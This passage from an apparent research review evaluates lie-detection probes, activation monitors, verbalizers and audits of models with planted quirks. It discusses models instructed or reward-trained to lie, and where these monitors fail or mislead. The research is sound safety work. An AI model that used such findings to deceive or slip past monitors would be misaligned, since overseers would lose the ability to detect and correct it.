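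The researchers trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. As in the ally-and-rival game, a probe could learn to predict either the correct answer or the model's upcoming output. Probes in the middle layers usually continued to predict the correct answer, but those in later layers sometimes predicted the output.

Mallen and colleagues used only Alice's questions to choose a layer, taking the earliest one at which the probe's advantage over guessing was at least 95 percent of the best at any layer. Their best method then recovered 89 percent of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, they trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's difficult ones. The best transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.79 for truth, which recovered about 75 percent of the gap between a probe for Bob's answers (0.53) and a truth probe on Alice's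 difficult questions (0.87).

Most of these answers, unlike the stated bit, did not appear in the prompt, so the probes can't have been reading a copy of the answer. But some prompts asked whether Bob *thinks* a city is a capital, and a wrong answer to those may be an accurate report of Bob's opinion rather than a lie.

Jayabahu's results partly agree. In the reward-trained Gemma models, probes trained on ally trials still tracked the truth at layer 16 and reversed only at later layers. But when the instructed Gemma model had to infer the bit, ally-trained probes never scored above 0.551 at any layer tested, while probes trained on both roles reached 1.000. Probing an early layer can therefore help, but developers can't count on finding one that works.

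### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers can compare a model under several conditions by refitting a probe for each one, or by training a single probe and applying it frozen to all of them. Jayabahu did both with an instructed Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 wordings of the instruction about rivals. Jayabahu trained the frozen probe on ally trials under one reference wording and refitted a probe on ally trials under each of the other wordings.

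The probes disagreed most when the model was given an especially forceful instruction to lie on every rival request. On the same rival trials, the frozen probe had a truth AUROC of 0.986 and the refitted probe had one of 0.080. The weights, prompts and activations were identical, so the whole difference came from the probes. The usual check on held-out ally trials did not reveal this difference, because both probes classified every one of those trials correctly.

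Matching wordings by how often the model lied didn't solve the problem. Under two of the wordings, the model lied to rivals 80.3 and 80.5 percent of the time, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Twelve pairs of wordings had overall lying rates within five percentage points of each other, though they weren't matched in any other way. The median difference between their refitted scores was 0.335, and in five pairs one score was above chance and the other below. With the frozen probe, the median difference was 0.025 over the ten pairs for which Jayabahu had both scores.

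This also weakens the original comparison on Llama. Jayabahu trained a separate probe for each model in that comparison, and the score of 0.080 shows that an instructed Llama can also produce a reversed score without reward training. The gap between 0.000 and 0.985 may therefore reflect which of two available signals each probe picked up.

The frozen probe isn't always the better choice. Jayabahu took a probe trained on both roles in the stated-bit game and applied it unchanged to the inferred-bit game. On the reward-trained Gemma model, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. The activations still contained the information, but the frozen probe's direction no longer matched it. The two scores came from different sets of trials, although that could hardly explain so large a gap.

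### The same problem outside the game

Many deception probes learn from pairs of instructions. The researcher gives the model the same factual sentence twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest, and trains the probe to tell the two cases apart. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B and scored them on the same validation data. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7 percent for the layer and 2.5 percent for the set of facts. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0 percent.

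On one part of the MASK honesty benchmark, a probe had an AUROC of 0.374 with the standard instructions and 0.697 with instructions about dishonesty under pressure. Probes trained directly on examples from each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations usually contained the information even when the standard probe scored poorly. Jayabahu does not claim that the ambiguity between truth and prescribed answer caused the 0.374 score, since the labels in that study were different.

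Instruction pairs have an ambiguity of their own, between being told to lie and actually lying. Suppose a model lies at rate h after the honest instruction and at rate d after the dishonest one. If both instructions appear equally often, the two labels agree on a share of trials equal to

½[(1 − h) + d].

For one Llama-3.1-8B model in the game, h was 0.118 and d was 0.688, so the instruction labels and the lying labels agreed on 78.5 percent of trials. If a model obeys perfectly, they agree on every trial, and no test on those trials can distinguish a lie detector from an instruction detector. Jayabahu trained probes on several wordings of the instructions and checked whether they could pick out the trials on which Gemma actually lied. In the two tests with enough data, the final-layer AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080. The wordings used to train and test such a probe can therefore affect which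 trials it ranks as lies.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a similar pattern with more varied statements. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and fiction. The probes transferred well among these, but had AUROCs of only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with the user and when it was prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person. In the second setting, a true statement counted as the lie. A probe trained in that setting had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth, as one would expect if it had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

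Training a probe on all the settings together gave high scores on every one, as training on both roles did in the game. But Ying and colleagues warn that a new type of deception could evade a broadly trained probe.

### Steering with the better probe

Jayabahu used steering, which adds a multiple of a probe's direction to the activations, to test whether the model uses the bit that the probes decode. On the reward-trained Gemma model, steering with the direction from the probe trained on both roles made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times the typical length of the activations.

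The instructed Gemma model was easier to steer. On rival trials with a secret bit of 1, varying the push along that direction moved the share of truthful answers between 36.5 and 52.4 percent. The direction from the ally-trained probe had a much larger effect, moving the share between 16.1 and 92.9 percent, even though that probe was worse at decoding the truth. The two directions were nearly identical in the early layers but about 57 degrees apart at layer 32, where these tests took place, so one isn't the other with its sign reversed.

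The large effect may have little to do with truth. Jayabahu applied the same push on every trial, so a push towards answering "1" would produce more truthful answers whenever the secret bit was 1. In the inferred-bit game on Qwen2.5-14B, pushing along the ally-trained direction raised the share of truthful answers from 52.6 to 68.9 percent when the bit was 1, but lowered it from 18.6 to 11.4 percent when the bit was 0. This looks like a bias towards one answer, but the model may also use a representation of the bit.

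The weak effect of the other direction also doesn't prove that the model ignores the truth. When Jayabahu removed this direction from the activations, behaviour didn't change, but a new probe still recovered the bit perfectly, so the model could have used the remaining information. The fitting method may matter too. Mallen and colleagues found that directions from logistic regression, the method Jayabahu used, influenced their models' answers much less than the difference between average activations for true and false statements.

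The feature removals by Tiwari and colleagues show that changing a model's answers is different from making it honest. They prompted Gemma to answer incorrectly, then removed 16 of the features that mattered to both the probe and the answer. This changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy did not improve from 40 percent.

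## Internal evidence compared with what the model visibly outputs

Researchers can test whether a detector relies on a model's internals without building a second model. They keep the model's visible text fixed, remove the detector's access to the computation that produced it, and measure how much the detector's accuracy drops. If it doesn't drop, the detector can do equally well without the internals.

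### A model that always answers YES

A small Qwen model answered YES to every question about logical conclusions, so its answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones that differed by a single edit. Villuri and colleagues trained a linear probe on one of the model's layers, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.964. They always tested the probe on a logical structure absent from its training data.

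The gap between the model's scores for YES and NO already contained most of the information, with an AUROC of 0.887, though the result could easily be mistaken for hidden knowledge. The model never answered NO because the gap was always positive, on average 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would switch. Moving that threshold raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt instead raised it to 81.4 percent, mostly by shifting the scores relative to the threshold.

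| What the researcher looks at | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more probable of YES and NO (accuracy) | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| The gap between the two scores (AUROC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| A probe on the activations (AUROC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

If a control matched the smallest model's answers but not its probabilities for YES and NO, the probe's entire 0.464 advantage over guessing would look like evidence from inside the network. A control that also matched those probabilities would leave less than 0.08 to attribute to the network's internals, and only about 0.01 in the two larger models.

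Even the 0.08 may be an overestimate, because the gap uses only two of the vocabulary's many tokens, and the full probabilities usually determine what a linear probe can find in the last layer. But the probe on the smallest model used an earlier layer, so some of its lead may still come from information that never reaches the output.

The gap can also be a misleading baseline. Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. With one ordering of the options, the gap's AUROC in the 4-billion-weight model fell to 0.03, which means the scores still separated the conclusions almost perfectly, but in reverse. A researcher who read 0.03 as a failure to separate them would greatly overestimate what a probe adds.

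### Whether the probe was judging validity

A probe might recognise an odd-sounding conclusion without using the premises. Villuri and colleagues tested this by removing the premises from the prompt and, separately, by replacing them with premises from another problem. The probe scored 0.962 with the right premises, 0.817 with none and 0.828 with the wrong ones. It therefore kept about two thirds of its lead over guessing when the question of validity no longer made sense.

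The share depended on how the researchers had made the false conclusions. Negating a sentence often makes it sound implausible, and for negated sentences the conclusion alone gave 0.933. When the researchers swapped the roles of two things in a sentence and kept the same words, the conclusion alone gave only 0.592, compared with 0.915 with the premises. The role swaps are therefore better evidence that the network had computed something from the premises.

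They also built a task with no such clues. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model judges whether a statement of where it ends up is true. Every false position was the true endpoint of some other path, so judging by position alone scored exactly 0.500. On paths of two or three moves, the probe scored 0.704 and the gap between YES and NO scored 0.587. On longer paths, they scored 0.581 and 0.538, both close to chance. The small model presumably couldn't follow the longer paths, which would leave little for a probe to detect.

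Text-only baselines matter even more when a model writes its own conclusions. Villuri and colleagues predicted whether such conclusions were correct from ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete. For the 4-billion-weight model, these features scored 0.947 under a strict standard of correctness, while a probe on the activations scored 0.818. Wrong conclusions were often fragments, which a reader could see from the text alone. The activations may contain information beyond what is visible in the text, but the usual experiment can't show it.

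*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found a mundane explanation for many cases in which a probe does better than the model's answers. The probes were much better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. The paper compared probes with answers on three sets of factual questions, using the older models GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The probes were always more accurate, by less than one point for GPT-J on one set and by more than 20 on another.

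Many of the disagreements arose when the model was confidently wrong and the probe was unsure. Earlier work used "deception" for cases where the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Such deception cases were common in only one of the three sets, where the probe also made many errors. Liu and colleagues suspect that a better prompt would have changed the results there.

The comparison also gave the probe an advantage, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the model answered without any. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of questions, it answered more accurately than the probe on two of the three sets, by 6.9 and 4.0 points.

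### Tools that describe activations in words

An activation verbalizer, such as an activation oracle, is a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them or answers questions about them. Suppose the other model reads "United States" and the verbalizer correctly names the currency. The activations may have supplied only the words "United States", and the verbalizer may have added "dollar" from its own knowledge.

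Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods against a model that received the text and the question but no activations. Patchscopes, which needs no special training, copies a single token's activations into a prompt such as "The name of the city is". It does this once for each layer of the verbalizer and counts as correct if any of the resulting answers is right. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about the activations of a whole passage.

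The first set of tasks covered ordinary facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For the second, the researchers invented people and trained only the target model on their biographies. In one version, each person's country and tastes fitted their name. In another, the researchers shuffled these details among the people, and in a third, they made up both the names and the details. The table shows the share of correct answers. The row for ordinary facts is an average over six tasks, and the other rows cover only the country question.

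| Task | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary facts, Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Invented people, details fit the name | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Invented people, details shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Made-up names and details | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Answering questions about the ordinary facts didn't require the target model's activations. To check whether the verbalizer could have answered from the text alone, the researchers trained another model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations, then asked an ordinary Llama the same questions using only the reconstruction. That Llama also averaged 0.64.

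LIT's verbalizer had never seen the biographies of the first group of invented people, but its accuracy of 0.72 may have come from guessing based on their names, which can suggest a country. When the details no longer fitted the names, accuracy fell to 0.03, and the verbalizer's answers agreed better with the original details than with the shuffled ones that the target had learned. The comparison with the text-only score of 0.36 also slightly favors LIT, because the scoring counted only the first 20 tokens and LIT had trained its verbalizer to answer briefly.

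The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence than they seem. A correct answer required the verbalizer to produce made-up words it had never seen. The target model had learned the details, but the activations at the chosen layers may not have contained them. In a later version with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe on the target's activations was right only 18 to 38 percent of the time.

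In the most telling test, the researchers reversed the roles by training the verbalizer on the made-up people and giving it activations from a target that had never learned about them. A faithful description of those activations should not contain details about these people, yet LIT gave the right answer 12 to 45 percent of the time and Patchscopes 24 to 50 percent. When both models had learned the details, LIT was right 15 to 33 percent of the time and Patchscopes 18 to 47 percent. The two runs may not be exactly comparable, but there is no sign that the target's knowledge made a difference. Anyone using a verbalizer to look for a secret should therefore also run it on a model that lacks the secret.

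The tests above concerned facts, whereas Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a text-only control on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B said in 26 of 30 replies that a function in a short program returned values from 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in one of 30 replies.

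They turned thousands of such experiments into prediction tasks. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the chance that the edit would change the target model's behaviour. It did this with the conversation alone, or with one of three tools that read the target model's activations: an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in sentences) or labelled sparse autoencoder features. None of the tools improved its predictions over using the conversation alone, for either of two target models. The result was the same with two other predictor models.

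The tools changed some predictions, but the misleading cases offset the helpful ones. Their outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour without connecting them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included an explicit statement of the cause only 0.6 percent of the time. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that no one knows how well any tool could do on this task, because some of these effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find planted quirks, so the result doesn't show that they are useless.

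### Replacing the original computation

A text-only control also changes which model reads the text. If Claude predicts Gemma's behaviour as well as a probe on Gemma does, that may only mean that Claude interprets text very well. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) kept the target model and monitor type the same and changed only the version of the conversation that the model processed.

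The main task used online posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. The user added a hint, such as "I think the author is in the wrong", and the model answered A or B. The monitor had to predict whether the answer would have been different without the hint. It was a small set of added weights, active only after the conversation ended, so it could use the model's activations without altering them.

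First, the researchers checked that such a monitor can use information that isn't in the text. They added a random vector to the model's activations, with a positive or negative sign, and trained monitors to report the sign. The monitors succeeded when the vector was large enough.

The main comparison used separate monitors, each trained and tested on either the original conversation or one of three substitutes. All the monitors had to predict what happened in the original. On four models with 12 to 32 billion weights, the monitors of the original computation had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98.

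| Substitute | What stays the same | What changes | AUROC lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased | Meaning, chat format and final answer | The wording of the post | 0.067–0.102 |
| Serialized | The exact wording and final answer | The whole conversation becomes one labelled user message | 0.004–0.014 |
| System-prompted | The exact wording, chat format and final answer | An added system prompt says that the conversation is a replay | 0.005–0.022 |

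The original computation therefore added very little when the exact wording was available, but this small advantage was fairly consistent. Over five training runs, the advantage's 95 percent interval was above zero for both exact-wording substitutes on three of the four models. On the fourth, Gemma-4-12B, the interval included zero for both.

Paraphrasing reduced performance more, probably in part because it changed the model's behaviour. On 13 to 17 percent of the test posts, the hint changed the model's answer under one wording but not the other. On those posts, the paraphrase monitor was reading a computation whose correct label was the opposite of the one it had to predict. The drop can't be attributed entirely to missing internals, because the original wording was missing too.

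Oldfield and colleagues also tried a baseline that used the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. A narrow preference for the hinted answer suggests that the model would have chosen differently without the hint. The baseline scored 0.92 to 0.96, so on this task, too, the output probabilities contained most of the information the monitor used. It was much less reliable on posts where paraphrasing changed the label, scoring up to 0.275 lower than on the rest. The monitors of the original computation also did worse on those posts, but they were still the best on average, often by a larger margin than on the other posts.

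In a second task, a model reviewed proposed changes to a program, and a note in the data claimed that a human had already approved them. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have rejected the change without the note. On Qwen3-14B, it scored 0.94 with the original computation, 0.93 with the added system prompt, 0.91 when serialized and 0.88 when paraphrased. The log-probability baseline scored only 0.56. On Gemma-4-12B, the baseline scored slightly higher than the monitor (0.82 against 0.80), but there was less than half as much data, so the difference could be due to chance. The serialized version also left out the instructions for using tools, so it changed more than the format.

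With each of these substitutes, the monitor still uses the target model's internals, because the target model processes the new version and computes fresh activations. The results show that a monitor rarely needs the particular computation that produced an answer, but they don't show that it could do as well with no access to the model.

### Whether a model can predict itself better than another model can

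Some researchers think that a model's statements about itself, though visible text, can draw on internal information that outsiders lack. The usual test compares the model's predictions about itself with those of a second model trained on the same examples of the first model's behaviour.

In the original study, *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave a model a hypothetical prompt and asked about a property of the reply it would give, such as the second letter or whether a number would be even. The model had to answer without writing the reply first. They fine-tuned it on 30,000 such questions about itself, then trained a different model on the same questions and answers, and tested both on new tasks.

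| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the other model did, so the gap can't be due to one of them being more capable. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 percent. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 of Claude's answers to change its behaviour, without including any questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions about itself afterwards matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time.

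The advantage was limited to simple cases. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when the reply was long, such as a film review. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer after being asked "Are you sure?" 74.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted what Llama would do 76.5 percent of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves by computing the reply they would give to the hypothetical prompt and then extracting its second letter. In *Can LLMs Introspect? A Reality Check*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that this counts as privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states and not only on the input. But they argue that introspection in a strong sense also requires second-order computation, in which the network represents something about its own processing. Self-simulation needs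 only the ordinary computation of a reply, so they accept the result but question whether it should be called introspection.

It is also unclear whether only the model itself has this advantage or whether any model that behaves like it would too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes earlier work which found that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, but have no extra advantage in predicting themselves. Binder's second models were poor controls for this because the researchers deliberately chose pairs that behaved differently. A better control would be a student with different starting weights, distilled from the first model until it gave the same replies. If the student learned to predict the first model as well as that model predicts itself, shared behaviour would be enough to explain the advantage.

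In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for the similarity explanation, although they favour privileged access. They trained several models to describe what directions in Llama-3.1-8B's activations respond to. The first column below is a judge's score for descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. The second measures how well descriptions of ordinary activations predicted where similar activity would occur. Both are out of 100.

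| Model giving the description | Features | Ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after aligning its activations with the target's | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without that step | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The earlier Llama did as well as the target, and aligning the activations helped the largest model considerably. Singh and colleagues attribute this kind of advantage to architecture, since a model already computes with its own activations and any other model must learn to translate them.

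Later comparisons are mixed. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. They then trained each model on data about the other, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models received a record of their own past behaviour and predicted what they would do next. Their predictions correlated at 0.19 with what they did, compared with 0.28 for an outside model given the same record.

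By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanation of an answer was more useful for predicting its behaviour on related questions than an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. This held even when the other model was stronger. However, the models were matched only on the answer being explained, so the other model may have reached it for different reasons and explained those.

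*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter match on the visible text. A model writes a sentence and then judges its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Other models make the same judgement from the same prompt and sentence. If they are equally accurate, the sentence is enough to explain the first model's success.

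Singh and colleagues applied text-only controls to two other kinds of self-report. In the first, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained a probe on the input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each token before any layer processes it. The probe matched or beat the models, so success at this task doesn't require access to later activations.

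The second comes from Lindsey, who added a vector representing a concept to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected "thought". The text alone doesn't reveal the injection, but a model might report one only because it is reacting to something unusual. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and nothing was injected. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had seemed able to detect injections, often reported one on these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate option, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no intervention. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude model, and they expect that training could teach models to distinguish injections from manipulated prompts.

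## The same planted behaviour instilled by different training methods

Even when a tool needs access to a network's internals, its results may depend on how the network was trained. Researchers can measure this by planting the same behaviour in several copies of a model, using a different training method for each, and comparing how easily the tool finds the behaviour in each copy.

*AuditBench* is a set of models with hidden behaviours for testing auditing techniques. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) varied how they trained the models because some training methods make a model systematically easier to audit. They did not equalise how often each version showed its behaviour, but Szablewski and colleagues did.

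### Three quirks and seven methods

The three planted quirks were harmless. Cake models state eight false facts about baking, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F and put straight into the freezer to cool. Italian-food models favour Italian dishes when a conversation turns to food, and submarine models bring up submarines in military contexts. The base models were OLMo-2-1B, whose training data are public, and Google's Gemma-3-1B. Both have about a billion weights.

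The researchers used three kinds of training data:

- example conversations in which the assistant shows the quirk
- invented documents, such as news articles and advertisements, that express the quirk indirectly
- pairs of replies, one with the quirk and one without, for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the other

They used each kind both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data, making six methods that add the quirk to a finished model. For the seventh, they reran OLMo's own DPO phase, which uses about 378,000 pairs, after changing or adding pairs so that less than 2.5 percent carried the quirk. This integrated method is closer to how a developer might give a model a quirk by accident, but it takes far more training. The integrated OLMo submarine model was trained on 385,283 pairs, while the one trained by DPO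 on quirk pairs alone used 368.

Seven methods, three quirks and two base models give 42 models. Another 14 are cake models retrained with the data in a different order, and 5 are submarine models retrained on a different dataset, which brings the total to 61.

Another 96 models were students, distilled from their teachers' written replies. The teachers were the 42 models and six others that had no quirk training but were prompted to show the quirk. Each teacher had two students, one trained only on its replies to quirk-related prompts and the other also on its replies to general prompts. OLMo teachers had Gemma students, and Gemma teachers had OLMo students.

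### How closely the models matched

A language model judged each model's replies to 435 prompts on the relevant subject and counted how often the quirk appeared. The integrated OLMo models showed it in 30.6 percent of replies about cakes, 11.5 percent about food and 80.5 percent about military matters. In the main comparison, all but two of the directly trained models came within six percentage points of their integrated counterparts. The two exceptions, both OLMo cake models trained on documents, were six to seven points lower.

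A six-point band is tight for the submarine behaviour but loose for the Italian food behaviour. The original OLMo already favours Italian dishes in 3.0 percent of replies, so training added 6.2 points in the weakest version and 11.5 in the strongest, nearly twice as much.

The researchers also checked whether the quirks appeared in other subjects. On 1,000 general prompts, the directly trained models showed their quirk 0.14 percent of the time on average, and never more than 1.0 percent. The prompted teachers showed theirs up to 12.5 percent of the time, so the researchers left them out of the main results.

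The researchers checked whether the quirks were obvious from ordinary replies. They had another language model, which had not been told the quirks, read each model's replies to 20 unrelated prompts and guess what was odd about the model. A judge scored the guesses from 1 to 5 for relevance to the real quirk. Most models scored close to 1, but the two OLMo submarine models trained on documents scored noticeably higher. The main results exclude those two models, their two Gemma counterparts and the eight students of all four. They also exclude one Italian-food student because its replies were incoherent.

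### The four tools

In the main tests, all four tools analysed activation differences. The researchers ran the same text through the quirk model and an ancestor (a checkpoint from before the quirk training), then subtracted one set of activations from the other.

- The activation oracle describes the differences in words. Another model reads 250 descriptions and guesses the quirk, and a judge marks the guess right or wrong.
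- Steering uses the average difference while the model answers unrelated prompts. If the difference encodes the quirk, the steered replies should exaggerate it. Another model compares them with normal replies and guesses the quirk.
- The logit lens turns the difference into a ranked list of words. The score is the total probability of the quirk-related words among the top 100.
- The Jacobian lens gives the same kind of list and score, but its correction for the later layers helps most in early ones.

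The oracle and steering tests used prompts unrelated to the quirks, and the model that made the guesses was not told what to look for. The lens test was easier because the judge that picked out relevant words was told the quirk.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles of this kind on about a million examples. The tasks included answering yes-or-no questions about a passage and predicting nearby words. All the activations came from unmodified models, so an oracle must generalise beyond its training data to read a fine-tuned model.

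### How much the training method mattered

Equally quirky OLMo models can have very different logit lens scores. The table gives each model's quirk rate and its lens score at the best layer, both in percent. Dashes mark the excluded models.

| Training method | Cake: quirk rate | Cake: lens score | Submarine: quirk rate | Submarine: lens score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 30.6 | 0.2 | 80.5 | 3.4 |
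| DPO, mixed data | 29.7 | 0.03 | 77.5 | 9.5 |
| DPO, quirk data only | 28.5 | 0.07 | 74.9 | 20.8 |
| Conversations, mixed data | 29.0 | 0.01 | 76.6 | 16.2 |
| Conversations, quirk data only | 30.6 | 0.04 | 75.2 | 68.7 |
| Documents, mixed data | 24.4 | 2.1 | – | – |
| Documents, quirk data only | 23.4 | 2.4 | – | – |

The submarine model trained only on conversations scored 20 times as high as the integrated one, although it mentioned submarines slightly less often. Among the cake models, the two trained on documents scored by far the highest and showed the quirk least. A stronger quirk can't explain either gap. (Many of the low scores may be noise, which the researchers estimated by scoring models for a quirk they didn't have.)

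The ranking of the methods changed with the quirk, the tool and sometimes the base model. Most consistently, the integrated models had the lowest or second-lowest oracle and steering scores for every quirk, or came very close. A tool that works well on models made by one method may therefore work badly on models that behave the same but were made by another.

The source of the data also affected detection. For the main submarine models, the researchers rewrote replies from existing datasets. When they instead generated the prompts and replies from scratch, the quirk was generally harder to detect with the logit lens and steering at similar quirk rates. They have not worked out which features of the data are responsible.

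Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it lowered the oracle's accuracy substantially twice, raised it substantially twice and left it about the same four times. About 36 percent of the dataset used for most of the mixing turned out to be duplicates, so those models probably saw less varied text than intended.

Three runs of each training method for the cake quirk, with the data shuffled differently each time, gave similar scores, so data order is unlikely to explain the gaps between methods. But the tools mostly scored near the bottom of the scale on the cake models, which left little room for the scores to vary. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the test with the other quirks.

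The tools also depended heavily on having an ancestor model to subtract. The logit lens's score on the submarine model fell from 68.7 percent to about 0.001 percent when the researchers applied it to the model's own activations at the same layer. Without the subtraction, oracle accuracy on the Italian-food models was roughly the same for every training method. So the effect of training history depends on how a tool is used, and an auditor of a commercial model may have no suitable ancestor.

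Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Models with a billion weights are probably too small for sophisticated behaviour, and a fondness for submarines may be a poor stand-in for deception. Small differences remained in leakage and in detectability from outputs. Each quirk was matched at only one rate, so the study can't show how a tool's success changes as a quirk becomes more frequent. The integrated method altered only one phase of training, and the researchers expect quirks instilled in earlier phases to be harder to find.

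### Distilled students as controls

Distillation had the largest overall effect. The oracle's average accuracy was 41.1 percent on directly trained models and 16.3 percent on students distilled from trained teachers. Accuracy was lower on the students for every quirk and both base models, by 5.3 to 55.0 percentage points.

Each student was compared with directly trained models that had the same base model, so the change of base between teacher and student does not explain the drop. Differences in quirk rate explain little of it, since the ten OLMo students of trained teachers in the main results showed the submarine quirk in about 71 percent of replies, compared with 77 percent for the directly trained OLMo models.

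The teacher's own training also mattered:

| Model | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Integrated DPO models, trained directly | 10.8% |
| Students of teachers given DPO after their normal training | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |

This implies that the teachers' replies must have differed in other ways, even though their quirk rates matched. All the students learned from conversations, and those with the same base model started from the same weights, so a teacher's history could reach a student mainly through the replies the teacher wrote. (The amount of training also varied a little, because the researchers adjusted it to match the rates.) Some of the differences between the teachers might therefore be detectable from text alone.

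The result also shows a risk in using distillation to make an output-matched control. Suppose researchers fine-tune an informed model directly and distil a control that lacks the secret. If an oracle scores 25 points higher on the informed model, the whole gap may come from the difference in training method, because a gap of that size appeared here between models with the same quirks.

Distilling both models wouldn't solve the problem. A student picks up a quirk from the teacher's replies, so a secret that the teacher never reveals would usually be lost. Researchers could instead give the informed model the same final training as the control, as Lee and colleagues did with their Korean-speaking student, and then check that the secret survived.

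### Why narrow training is easy to read

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct fine-tuning affects a model's style. A larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote or rewrote much of the quirk data, so the data probably doesn't read like OLMo's or Gemma's own replies. A student instead learns from a small model's replies, which show the quirk in that model's ordinary style.

An earlier study makes some kind of mark plausible. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion weights. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, then averaged the activation differences at each of the first five tokens.

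Those averages revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, and its differences decoded to words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the reply mentioned a cat coffee.

They then gave the decoded words and some steered replies to GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to the fine-tuned model and its original. GPT-5 identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the organisms. Without the decoded words and steered replies, it did so for 39 percent, even with 50 prompts.

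Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can predict the examples better by favouring cakes whatever the input. They tested this on three models by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction of the average difference with the original model's. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the bias towards the training subject had been harming their predictions. The third, Gemma, became slightly worse, but replacing its activations along unrelated directions had a similar effect.

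Broad training in chat left little or no trace. This suggests that tests on narrowly trained model organisms exaggerate how well a tool would work on behaviour that arises in ordinary training.

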